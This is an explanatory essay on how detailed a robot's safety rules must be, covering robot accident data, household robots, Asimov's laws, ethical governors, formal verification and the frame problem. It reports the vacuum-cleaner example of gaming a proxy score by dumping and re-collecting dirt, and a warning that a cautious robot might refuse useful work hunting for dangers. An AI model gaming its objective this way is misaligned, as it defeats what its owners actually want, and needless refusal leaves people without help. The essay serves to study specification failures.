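# How much detail a robot's rules need to prevent unintended harm before machines are sentient

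## What is being asked, and why can a machine be dangerous without being sentient?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them under the control of a computer. Its behavior depends on the program its makers wrote, any training they gave it, and its user's instructions. Engineers use the word "specification" for a statement of what such a machine must and must not do. A specification can consist of ordinary sentences, logical formulas, program code, or a numerical score that training is meant to raise. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) points out that proof, testing and monitoring all need a specification to start from, because nobody can show that a machine behaves properly without first writing down what "properly" means.

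No specification mentions everything people care about. The question is how detailed a robot's rules must be to prevent unintended harm, and whether people can write them in advance for a machine that works somewhere as untidy as a home. Proposed answers range from the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws for his fictional robots to long technical standards.

### Sentience, general intelligence and harm

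People often say that the rules should be ready before robots become sentient. That wording tends to confuse sentience, the capacity to feel, with general intelligence, which is competence across most of the tasks that people can do, with or without feeling. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes intelligence as mainly about doing and consciousness as mostly about being. He attributes the confusion to human psychology, because people know that they are conscious and like to think that they are intelligent, so they assume that the two go together everywhere.

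VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, treats competence and consciousness as separate properties and imagines a magic wand that adds only consciousness to an existing AI system. The system would be exactly as competent as before, and it is hard to see why it would be any more dangerous. VanRullen also quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which you have read a program's code and concluded that running it will destroy humanity. If someone then told you that the code also produces consciousness, your prediction would not change. Both writers have human extinction in mind, but the argument applies equally to a road accident. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* observes that a pedestrian hit by a driverless car is no better or worse off if the car has feelings. The same page answers the objection that machines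 cannot have goals with the example of a heat-seeking missile, which has a goal in the sense that matters to the person it is chasing because it steers toward them.

Whether any machine is or could be sentient remains an open question. Some theories of consciousness rule it out for programs running on conventional chips, others allow it, and VanRullen finds no consensus among researchers. He discusses two ways the answer might affect safety. A conscious machine might feel empathy and so hold back from hurting people, or consciousness might be necessary for very high levels of intelligence. The first possibility matters here because empathy could in principle prevent some harms that the written rules do not cover. But VanRullen treats consciousness as necessary for empathy, not sufficient, so even a robot known to be sentient would not necessarily be kind, and its sentience would be a poor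 reason to leave a rule out.

Harm does not require general intelligence either. In 1979 a robot arm that retrieved parts in an American car plant struck and killed a worker, the first robot-related death in the United States. The arm kept working, and half an hour passed before anyone found the victim. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the federal census of fatal work injuries and found 41 more deaths. Most involved traditional industrial machines, which are far from general intelligence. In 32 of the deaths, the robot was recorded as moving under its own power when it made contact with the victim. The true total may be higher, since the census has no code for robots and Layne had to search short written accounts for keywords. In South Korea, Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial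 Robots*, counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 88% of which involved crushing or collision.

Many of these accidents involved human error. Lee and colleagues trace 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area, and many of the American victims were clearing a jam or doing other maintenance on a machine that still had power. Workers had to enforce the rule "do not move while a person is within reach" themselves, by cutting the power and locking it off. If the robot's own control had no such condition, one human lapse was enough to cause an accident. A machine that acts on the world and lacks a relevant constraint can kill someone without feeling or understanding anything.

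### A robot that can clean a kitchen

Factories long managed this problem by putting the robot in a cage, but a household robot cannot work in one. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses the instruction "clean the kitchen" to show how much a short sentence leaves out. The owner also has expectations that nobody states to a human cleaner. The robot should not mix bleach with ammonia, which together give off toxic gas. It should also not leave plastic on a hot stove or throw away the letter lying on the counter.

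Sinha and colleagues define a generalist robot as one that takes an instruction, for example in ordinary language, along with sensor data, and acts on the world to carry out the instruction. By late 2026 such robots existed, with large gaps in their abilities. In July 2026 the AI laboratory Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models for controlling robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that it can make a humanoid walk, crouch and reach to tidy a cluttered room, and can carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid running the model walked to the table, picked up the can, carried it to the bin and put it in. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, the models can also coordinate two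 robots on one job, and a user can redirect a robot in everyday language while it works.

Fine handwork lags behind. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports DeepMind's own figures, in which a two-fingered gripper succeeds at precise insertion 89.6% of the time and a five-fingered hand seals a ziplock bag 40% of the time. Parada concedes that the robots still need to move faster, and notes that most robots in use only repeat narrow programmed sequences or follow a remote operator. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, has hands that can sense touch and control their force, but still lacks the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require.

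*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes results that Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, reported in September 2026. Its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in before, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. The other 44% is not a rate of harm, because the measure does not separate a towel left on the floor from a broken lamp. Still, a robot at this level can plausibly open the cupboard under the sink and take out two bottles, and it will do so in kitchens its designers have never seen.

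### Where a robot's rules are

It would be convenient if a robot's rules were all in one document. In practice their location depends on how engineers built the machine.

The oldest arrangement is a controller that a programmer writes by hand as explicit conditions and actions, such as "if anything comes within 30 centimetres of the arm, stop." Anyone who knows the programming language can read these rules and see when one is missing. If no rule covers a situation, the robot does whatever the other rules produce.

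A trained policy, by contrast, is a mathematical function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into movements. Training adjusts its internal numbers until the movements score well or resemble the examples. The score and the examples make up most or all of the specification, which may contain no rule about glassware, only many demonstrations in which people happened to put glasses down gently. Figure's trials give an idea of how much the examples contribute. Its model completed 56% of the household trials when trained with the company's dataset of human behaviour, and 9% without it. Abeywickrama and colleagues criticise developers for often specifying learned systems by measures of optimisation and efficiency instead of stating requirements based on what the people affected need.

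A robot that takes instructions in language runs several models in layers. In Gemini Robotics 2, one model talks to the user, observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress. A second, a vision-language-action model, converts camera images and a step described in words into motor commands. There may be another layer below that. *CLIFT* (2026), a study that adapts a Gemini Robotics model to a small humanoid, describes a vision-language-action policy that sets target angles for the arms and hands and a target speed and direction for the legs. A separate controller, trained by trial and error, then handles balance and the individual joints. The upper policy issues 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and plans again only when that time is up.

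If the only rule about children's fingers is one the upper policy has learned, it could take up to 1.6 seconds to have any effect in this design, so a rule about stopping belongs in a lower layer. A rule about bleach needs a higher layer, since the layer that balances the body has no information about what is in a bottle. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that correctly plans to pick up a bag of crisps and then crushes them with its grip. They also warn that mismatched timing or representations between layers can produce unsafe behaviour that neither layer would produce alone. A kitchen robot's specification therefore consists of the owner's sentence, any standing rules in the planner, the training data and the controller's code, and no one person is likely to have written all of it.

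### What "detail" means

Calls for more detailed rules can mean more rules, more precise rules, or rules that cover more situations. A set of rules can have one of these qualities without the others. The single rule "Never cause harm" applies in every kitchen but is very imprecise, while "Never grip a wine glass with more than five newtons" is precise but applies to only one kind of object. Adding a hundred rules about glasses and plates would make the list longer but still wouldn't cover bleach.

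The less a rule leaves to interpretation, the more precise it is. The British Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as possible but not to "cut in". Abeywickrama and colleagues note that this wording suits human readers but not machines. Learner drivers spend much of their training on special cases like this, and much of the driving test checks that they interpret the rules the same way. A robot needs either a number in place of "cut in" or some trained equivalent of the driver's judgement. It also needs to be able to detect the condition a rule names, however precise the rule is. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot with no sense of smell, told "Never serve spoiled milk", cannot tell that the milk is off.

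Coverage is harder to judge because the missing items are not written down. Lee and colleagues examined three risk assessments from Korean electronics manufacturers, which listed 27, 10 and 33 hazards (conditions that can lead to harm). The hazards were mostly mechanical, with some electrical, ergonomic and managerial ones. None of the assessments covered the operator's own state or habits, although psychological and personal factors were among the causes of about two-thirds of the injuries the researchers analysed. Listing more mechanical hazards would not have filled this gap.

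Developers can improve coverage by adding rules or by limiting the situations a machine will face. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that developers of driverless cars mostly do the second. They define an operational design domain, which states the conditions in which the car may operate, such as place, speed and weather. A home robot is harder to limit this way because people want one that will do whatever they ask.

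How much detail the rules need also depends on the kind of hazard. Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as a collision or a fall. Engineers have good mathematics for this. Semantic safety means avoiding harms that depend on what things are and mean, such as handing a one-year-old an uncut blueberry, putting a blanket on a space heater, or serving peanuts to a guest with an allergy. A robot can't tell from geometry alone that a heater is meant to get hot. The researchers consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. If they are right, a kitchen robot will need something other than a list to prevent at least some of these harms.

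### What a safety guarantee promises

Suppose the rules exist and engineers want to prove that the robot follows them. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the general form of what such a proof delivers:

*If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.*

Verification means checking that the machine has this property, or as Russell and colleagues put it, "Did I build the system right?" Validation, which they call validity, means checking that the specification matches what people want, or "Did I build the right system?"

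A verified robot can still do damage in two ways. One is that φ, the set of assumptions behind the proof, is false. If the proof assumed dry glasses, a wet one can slip out of a grip that would have held a dry one. This is less of a worry for ordinary software, which runs on a computer whose workings its designers know, than for a robot in a kitchen its designers know only in part. Russell and colleagues suggest that it may be more practical to verify that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. That makes the proof more feasible but gives the household limited protection. A robot that pours ammonia from an unlabelled bottle may be acting correctly given its information that the bottle holds water.

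The other way is that ψ is not what anyone wanted. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is meant to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container. Suppose the floor holds 50 grams of dirt and the robot gets one point for each gram it collects. Cleaning the floor once scores 50. If the robot then dumps the dirt and collects it again ten times, it scores 550, but the floor is no cleaner than after the first pass. The best strategy under this score is to keep dumping and collecting the dirt forever. The robot has not malfunctioned or broken a rule. This behaviour requires only an action that releases dirt, a score that counts dirt collected, and a procedure for choosing whichever sequence of actions scores higher. The weight of dirt is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what the owner wants. Russell and colleagues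 recommend scoring the cleanliness of the floor instead, which fixes this problem but still gives the robot no reason to avoid making a mess elsewhere, such as by emptying its container into the bath.

The two failures can also combine. Suppose ψ requires a disinfected counter and φ includes the assumption that no other cleaning product is on it, but someone has just wiped the counter with ammonia. The robot applies bleach, which satisfies ψ but fills the kitchen with toxic gas. If φ had been true, nobody would have noticed that ψ doesn't prohibit toxic gas.

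Russell and colleagues remark that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code, and that no proof can certify the specification itself. To prove that satisfying the specification ψ leads to desirable behaviour, an engineer would need a separate formal definition of "desirable", and none exists. Such a definition would itself be a specification that someone would have to check.

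## Would a few general laws be enough?

Since no proof can certify a specification, people have to read it and judge it, and a short one is easier to judge. The most famous short specification for robots comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", published in March 1942, contains the Three Laws of Robotics, which amount to this:

1. A robot must not injure people, and must not "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
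2. It must obey people's orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless doing so would break one of the other two.

The laws mention no specific object, task or place, so they apply equally in a kitchen or a mine. They are also ranked, so a robot with two conflicting duties has a way to choose between them. Asimov later argued that they only spell out what people already expect of any tool: it should be safe to use, it should do its job unless that endangers the user, and it should last unless the job or someone's safety requires its destruction. A ground-fault interrupter follows the same order when it cuts the power because current may be flowing through a person. The laws are few and cover nearly everything, but they are very imprecise.

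*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) notes that nobody has seriously proposed that real robots follow the Three Laws. Engineers still use the laws as a test case because they are simple and widely known, and because trying to program them soon reveals what they leave unspecified.

### A deadlock on Mercury

"Runaround" is itself about a failure of the laws. Two men, Powell and Donovan, arrive with a robot called Speedy to restart an abandoned mining station on Mercury. Their life support will soon fail without selenium, so Donovan sends Speedy to get some from a nearby pool. The robot does not come back, and the men find it running in a huge circle around the pool and talking nonsense.

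Powell works out the cause. Something near the pool is dangerous to the robot. Under the Second Law, Speedy should go in despite the danger, but Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law. Donovan had also given the order casually, which weakened the Second Law's pull. The story gives no figures, but suppose the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a constant strength of 6, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 60 divided by the distance in metres. The push is 3 at 20 metres, so Speedy advances, and 12 at 5 metres, so it retreats. At 10 metres the push equals the pull, and Speedy circles the pool at that distance.

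Ordering Speedy to return has no effect. The men then put down oxalic acid, which can destroy Speedy, to drive it back to base. This only moves the balance point, just as doubling the push in the example above would move it from 10 metres to 20. Finally, Powell walks out into the lethal heat. The danger to him triggers the First Law, which overrides the other two, and Speedy rescues him.

Speedy follows the laws as they were intended, so ambiguous wording did not cause the loop. It happened because Speedy's makers ranked the laws by adjustable strengths, which can become equal. A strict ranking would have prevented the loop, but it would have sent an expensive robot to its possible destruction, which is presumably why the makers weakened the ranking. The First Law would also have prevented the loop if the order had told Speedy that the men would die without selenium. Asimov needed a plot,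 so the story doesn't show how often such failures would happen.

### Making the First Law computable

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked four questions about putting the First Law into a working program: how to formalise "harm", how a machine can avoid harmful actions without an impossible amount of computation, what it should do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm, and when it should stop a person from harming herself. In one of their examples, a construction robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

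They did not try to define harm in general. They gave designers two kinds of constraint in which to write down particular harms. The constraint *dont-disturb(C)* means that no action in the robot's plan may make the condition C false. The weaker *restore(C)* allows the robot to make C false for a while, provided that C is true again when the plan ends. More exactly, if W₀ is the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ the state after the j-th of n actions, the definitions are:

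*dont-disturb(C): if C is true in W₀, then C is true in every Wⱼ.*

*restore(C): if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.*

A dont-disturb constraint outranks the user's order, and the order outranks a restore constraint. A robot will therefore refuse an order it can carry out only by breaking a dont-disturb constraint, but it will leave a drawer open if the order requires that. Both kinds of constraint are judged against the starting state, so the robot has no duty to fix what was already wrong. This also means dont-disturb constraints can never contradict one another, since a robot that changes nothing satisfies them all.

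Before the planner adds an action to the robot's plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out the conditions, if any, under which the effect would violate the constraint. If such conditions exist, the planner must apply one of four repairs.

Suppose the robot is told to clean the kitchen, and its designer has written *dont-disturb(the air is free of toxic gas)* and *dont-disturb(each letter is intact or copied)*. The planner evaluates wiping the counter with bleach, an action whose description includes the effect "if there is ammonia on the counter, toxic gas forms". It also evaluates throwing away the letter on the counter.

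| Repair | When the planner can use it | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | The letter is already in shreds, so the robot may bin it |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition | Rinse off any ammonia before applying bleach |
| Evade | The constraint can be met in another way | Photograph the letter, then throw it away |
| Refuse | Always | Drop the bleach and look for a plan that uses soap |

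This is impressive for a mechanism that needs so little computation, since the time for each check grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Once the planner has a safe plan, it makes a second pass to tidy up. If the robot opened a cupboard and the designer wrote *restore(cupboard closed)*, closing it becomes a new goal. Weld and Etzioni note that cleaning a countertop may drop crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner checks the clean-up actions too, and adds either sweeping the floor or catching the crumbs as they fall. If it finds no way to meet one of these extra goals, it abandons that goal and tries the next.

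But under disavowal, if a little toxic gas is already in the air, the condition "free of toxic gas" is false from the start, so the constraint gives the robot no reason to avoid making more. The designer would have to write separate conditions for different concentrations, or replace yes-or-no conditions with something else, such as the numerical penalties for side effects that later researchers proposed.

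The designer's bigger job is to supply the lists. The designer has to think of preventing toxic gas and protecting letters, and must also list every change each action makes, because the planner does not work out indirect effects. If the entry for bleach omits the reaction with ammonia, the check finds no conflict and the robot starts wiping. Weld and Etzioni also assume that the robot has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has a predictable result. A kitchen with a family in it violates all of these assumptions. Weld and Etzioni present the scheme as an illustration of the technical issues, and list weakening the assumptions as the most important open problem.

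Weld and Etzioni had less success with the "inaction" half of the First Law. A constraint could name whose actions it covers, so that the robot cleans up after Sam, or prevents safety violations by everyone. But the robot has no description of what Sam is trying to do, and might put the flour away while he is still baking. They expected users to find such vigilance extremely annoying. They also warned that a robot with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it might be able to prevent.

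### Robots that intercept others

Twenty years later, Winfield and colleagues built a robot that did act on the inaction clause, in a very limited setting. They put a simulator inside the robot's control system. Every half-second, it simulated about 30 possible next actions, each for 10 seconds ahead, to predict what would happen to the robot and to anyone nearby. It then scored the danger to each of them, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into a hole.

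In the worked example, a person is walking toward a hole. If the robot stands still, its danger score is 0 and the person's is 10. If it moves into the person's path, they may collide, and both score 4. When the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person, so here it risks the collision. The rule makes "inaction" computable by scoring standing still like any other action.

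The experiments used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the simulator. Robot H stood in for the human. It drove straight ahead and steered away from obstacles, but could not detect the hole. H turned aside when A came close, and A saved H in every run.

The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, the same distance from the hole. A blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) reports 33 runs. A rescued one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14, although it had time to save at least one. Videos of the runs showed that A would start toward one robot, detect that the other was in danger, turn toward that one, and so lose the time it needed to reach either. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) explains that A could change its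 decision every half-second because the simulator ran continuously.

The result resembles Speedy's loop, except that here the two equal claims come from the same law. The First Law doesn't cover what a robot should do when it can protect only one of two people. The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing, partly because they thought ethicists should write it and partly because they wanted an evenly balanced test. A reader commenting on Winfield's post pointed out that in Asimov's later novel *The Robots of Dawn*, robots pick at random between equal harms and then stick to the choice. That would probably have prevented most of the 14 failures, but it is an extra rule, and it needs an exception for when the situation changes after the robot has chosen.

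A's perfect record with one robot at risk depended on narrow definitions of the First Law's terms. "Harm" meant entering a square whose position the engineers had supplied, and "human" meant a robot that turned away from obstacles. A could not have responded to a new hazard, because the simulator's model of the arena was fixed in advance.

### Proving that a robot follows the ranking

Roboticists call a component like A's simulator and rule an ethical governor. It is separate from the rest of the control system and reviews possible actions before the robot takes them. Because it is separate and fairly small, engineers can try to verify it. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the governor for a simulated five-by-five grid and examined it with a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program. They proved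 that the governor follows its ranking. If it selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole, every other available action would do so too.

They could not prove that no human would ever fall into the hole. In their grid simulation, one human never fell in, but the second did with a probability of about 72%. The robot always moved first to a far corner, the safe square nearest its destination, which put the hole between it and the second human. Nobody was in danger when it made that move, so the governor allowed it. The governor evaluates one action at a time and cannot detect that a harmless action now will leave only bad ones later.

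*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* describes how Bremner, Dennis and colleagues programmed all three laws and ran them on NAO humanoids. The governor compares possible tasks by how far each would keep the human from danger. It breaks ties by how well each task carries out the human's order, and then by how far each keeps the robot from danger. In one demonstration, the human stand-in ordered the robot to walk to a dangerous object, and it went. Speedy faced the same conflict between an order and his own safety, but this robot ranked the laws strictly and did not get stuck in a loop. In another demonstration, the robot intercepted the stand-in on its way to danger before carrying out an order. Each published demonstration is a single run, which the researchers describe as representative, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but give little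 evidence of how reliably it does.

The laws needed a good deal of added detail even in a bare arena with two objects. The researchers had to choose a distance at which danger begins (1.5 metres in most of the demonstrations) so that trivial differences in safety would not override orders. They also had to assume that people walk in straight lines toward objects and don't know which ones are dangerous. For one demonstration they added lower-ranked rules about where to intercept someone, including one that favours a short walk when danger is close because the robot might fall over.

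The time needed for proof grew quickly with the number of tasks the robot had to choose between. Checking each law took less than a minute with two tasks, but with three the researchers stopped the checker after a week. They then added the assumption that the comparisons are consistent, so that if task A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C, and checking each law took between 64 and 76 hours. They proved that the robot's choice follows the ranking, given its own calculations of who is in danger. They say nobody can show that such a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world.

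These governors remain laboratory work. Winfield wrote in July 2025 that no real-world ethical robots existed and none seemed likely for some years. He also came to doubt that they are desirable. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he argues that the risk of unscrupulous people tampering with a robot's ethics casts serious doubt on building ethical decisions into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

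### Can better wording close the gaps?

A common objection to the Three Laws is that they do not define "harm", or even "human". CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people, when it actually avoided sources of heat. A robot like that would also avoid a hot kettle. "Harm" is harder to define because it depends on who is involved and what they want. Taking away a knife prevents harm if a toddler is holding it, but is a nuisance if the cook is. Researchers have tried the laws as a prompt for language models, which already capture some of the everyday meaning of such words, but a conventional governor has only the definitions its designers give it.

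Improving the wording of the laws sometimes works. A strict ranking stops Speedy's loop, a tie-break would stop most dithering, and a distance threshold keeps the robot from dropping its work over a negligible risk. Each of these changes fixes a failure that somebody had already seen or imagined.

Fixing a law can also create a new gap. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", people work in low doses of radiation that are harmless to them but ruin robots, and the robots keep destroying themselves trying to rescue them. The makers delete the clause that forbids allowing harm through inaction. A robot could then drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing that it can catch the weight in time, and not catch it. The case is fictional, but the reasoning holds for any law that forbids injury without requiring rescue.

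A more ambitious reply is to write the laws in logic instead of words, so that designers can inspect exactly what they have asked for. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) tried this for a smart home, using the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. In a simplified version of their model, people being safe is worth +10 and having the lights on is worth −1, because lighting uses resources.

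If a fire starts at night, the house should turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, for a total of +9. But the lights being on counts as a bad consequence, and people need the lights to see their way out, so the rule forbids the plan and the house does not evacuate. Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully understood the conditions they were programming, and they think many people asked to approve the model would have missed the problem too. The original team could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating the use of resources as a further result of the lights being on, so that the bad consequence is no longer a means of escape.

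Writing the rule in logic let a checker test whether the house always evacuates in a fire, which nobody can do with "do no harm". But somebody has to think of fires at night and have the checker test for them. Dennis and Fisher draw the same distinction about the robot governed by the Three Laws. They verified that it follows its ranking, but did not validate the ranking against what people want.

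Even with better definitions, a robot would still have to predict the effects of its actions. The Conversation's *Why robots need to be able to say no* gives the example of a ball thrown out of a window, which may land harmlessly in the yard or bounce into a busy street and make a driver swerve. To apply the First Law, the robot has to predict which will happen. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that a governor can be no better than the simulator that makes its predictions, and theirs had to predict only holes and collisions. If a kitchen robot's simulator leaves out the reaction between bleach and ammonia, wiping an ammonia-covered counter with bleach gets a danger score of 0 for everyone in the room, and the governor allows it.

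## Can every relevant condition and consequence be written down?

A governor's simulator covers only the effects that somebody put into it, so the obvious remedy is to put in all of them. Researchers in logic-based AI have worked on this since the 1960s. They describe actions in sentences of formal logic, and a program deduces what will happen. Anyone who knows the notation can check the sentences for gaps, so this is about the most favourable setting for writing everything down.

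The oldest notation of this kind, the situation calculus, has names for actions, such as "wipe the counter", and for facts that actions can change, such as "the letter is on the counter". A kitchen has too many possible states for anyone to list an action's result in each one. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, point out that ten light bulbs, each on or off, have 1,024 possible states, and each further bulb doubles the number. Designers therefore state an action's main conditions and changes, which leaves open what stays the same, what changes indirectly, and what could stop the action from working.

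### What stays the same

Suppose a designer writes that wiping the counter makes it clean, and that the letter is on the table. A person would say the letter is still on the table after the robot wipes the counter, but this does not follow logically, because neither sentence rules out that wiping the counter moves the letter. The designer has to add a "frame axiom" stating that if the letter is on the table before the robot wipes the counter, it is still there afterwards. The frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969, is how to avoid writing such an axiom for nearly everything an action doesn't change.

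Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, puts the worst case at about 2mn frame axioms for m actions and n changeable facts. Each pairing of an action with a fact needs one axiom for when the fact is true and stays true, and another for when it is false and stays false. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 facts would need about 200,000 axioms, nearly all as obvious as "wiping the counter does not open the fridge".

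In 1991 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a much shorter method. Instead of going through the actions and listing what each one leaves alone, the designer goes through the facts and lists what can change each one. Suppose that putting the letter on the counter makes "the letter is on the counter" true, and picking it up makes it false. Reiter's method adds the assumption that nothing else changes this fact. The result is a successor-state axiom:

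*The letter is on the counter after action a if and only if a is "put the letter on the counter", or the letter was already there and a is not "pick up the letter".*

For any fact F, the general form is:

*F is true after a ⟺ a makes F true, or (F was true before a, and a does not make F false).*

A fact's successor-state axiom applies to every action, so the designer doesn't have to mention the 98 actions that leave the fact unchanged. Soutchanski counts one such axiom for each fact, plus one for each action stating when the robot can perform it. The example, with 1,000 facts and 100 actions, then needs 1,100 axioms instead of 200,000. It also needs 4,950 statements that differently named actions are different, but a short program can generate those.

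This saving depends on the assumption that the designer has listed every cause of every change, which makes omissions more dangerous. With separate frame axioms, if the designer wrote nothing about wiping and letters, the robot could conclude nothing about where the letter would be. With Reiter's axiom, the same omission lets the robot prove that the letter will stay on the counter, even if a wide sweep of the cloth would knock it into the sink.

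Soutchanski says that the method solves the frame problem only "sometimes". It requires that each action have a single certain outcome and that actions happen one at a time, and its axioms cannot express how long anything takes. Brachman and Levesque (2005) add that nothing may happen except through known actions, which excludes a child wandering in. The one-at-a-time condition matters because actions done together can have different effects from the same actions done in turn. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of a table with a glass of water on it. If two robots lift one end and then the other, the water may spill, but it need not spill if they lift both ends together.

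Researchers have since extended the logic to cover many of these cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". Here the problem is how to write the facts down compactly. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) separates this from the inferential frame problem, which is how to compute efficiently what an action leaves unchanged. A robot that keeps a full description of the kitchen could have to apply all 1,000 successor-state axioms after every wipe, even though 998 of the facts haven't changed.

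An older system called STRIPS avoids this by listing the facts each action adds and deletes, and leaving everything else in the database unchanged. Lespérance, in *Reasoning about Action and the Frame Problem*, notes that STRIPS works only when the robot has complete information about the current state. He thinks the general inferential problem is most likely unsolvable, and in a logic this expressive, no program can settle every question about what follows from the axioms.

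### What changes indirectly

If the robot carries a tray to the sink, the glasses on the tray move too. The ramification problem is how to account for indirect effects like this without writing all of them into the description of every action. Their number is easy to underestimate. For example, bleach and ammonia can mix when the robot wipes, sprays, mops, or empties a bucket into the sink, so a designer who works action by action has to remember to list the toxic gas as a possible effect of each one.

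The standard remedy is to write laws about the world separately from the actions. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues use the example of a light that is on only if two switches are both up or both down. The description of flipping a switch mentions only that switch, and the program then uses the law to work out whether the light is on. A kitchen robot could have the law "bleach and ammonia in the same place produce toxic gas", which would cover mopping and spraying as well as wiping. This improves on Weld and Etzioni's planner, which does not work out indirect effects.

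The method is still under development. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives a procedure for updating a store of facts and laws with an action's ramifications, or indirect effects. It proves that a new conclusion appears only if the action added some fact, and that an old one disappears only if the action removed at least one fact from every set that supported it. If an action's effects contradict the laws, the procedure detects the contradiction and does not silently repair it.

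Detecting conflicts with a law is useful because the law often doesn't determine what should happen. Suppose the law is that only one pan fits on a burner, and the robot tries to put a second pan there. The first pan might slide off, which would be an indirect effect, or the robot might be unable to put the second one down. Both outcomes satisfy the law, so the designer has to specify which one to expect. But a procedure can only detect conflicts with laws that someone has written down.

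### What could stop an action from working

The qualification problem is that no list of an action's preconditions is ever complete. In Lespérance's example, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it will also fail to start if someone has stolen the engine or put a potato in the tailpipe.

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes McCarthy's illustration of the same point. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the missionaries must never be outnumbered on either bank. Someone proposes walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. When McCarthy rules out bridges, the person suggests a helicopter. After hearing the intended solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then, once McCarthy has dealt with that, brings up a sea monster.

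Soutchanski's lecture follows the usual practice of ignoring "minor" qualifications and treating the listed preconditions as complete. If a robot is stacking toy blocks, a missed qualification makes the plan fail, but the consequences can be much worse when the action is a safety precaution. In the kitchen example, the planner made bleach safe to use by first rinsing any ammonia off the counter. Rinsing works only if the water is on, the robot can reach the whole spill, and the cloth isn't soaked in ammonia. If the designer hasn't listed the state of the cloth, the robot will rinse even with a soaked cloth, record the ammonia as gone, and apply the bleach.

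Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues think this problem arises because any description of a physical situation has to leave something out. They doubt that it is a problem about logic at all. If they are right, better notation can make the list of preconditions shorter or easier to maintain, but it cannot make the list complete.

### Reasoning by default

People cope with endless possible exceptions by ignoring them until they have a reason not to. Classical logic cannot do this because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. From the 1980s, researchers developed non-monotonic logics, in which a program can draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it later. For example, a program can conclude that Tweety flies from the premises that birds typically fly and that Tweety is a bird. If the premises also include that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins typically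 do not fly, the program concludes that Tweety does not fly.

With default rules, a designer can write "rinsing removes ammonia, unless something abnormal is the case" without listing the abnormal cases in advance. If someone later thinks of an exception, they can add it without rewriting the original rule, which is a large practical gain for a specification that people will revise for years. Defaults can also express what researchers call the common sense law of inertia, that a fact stays as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary.

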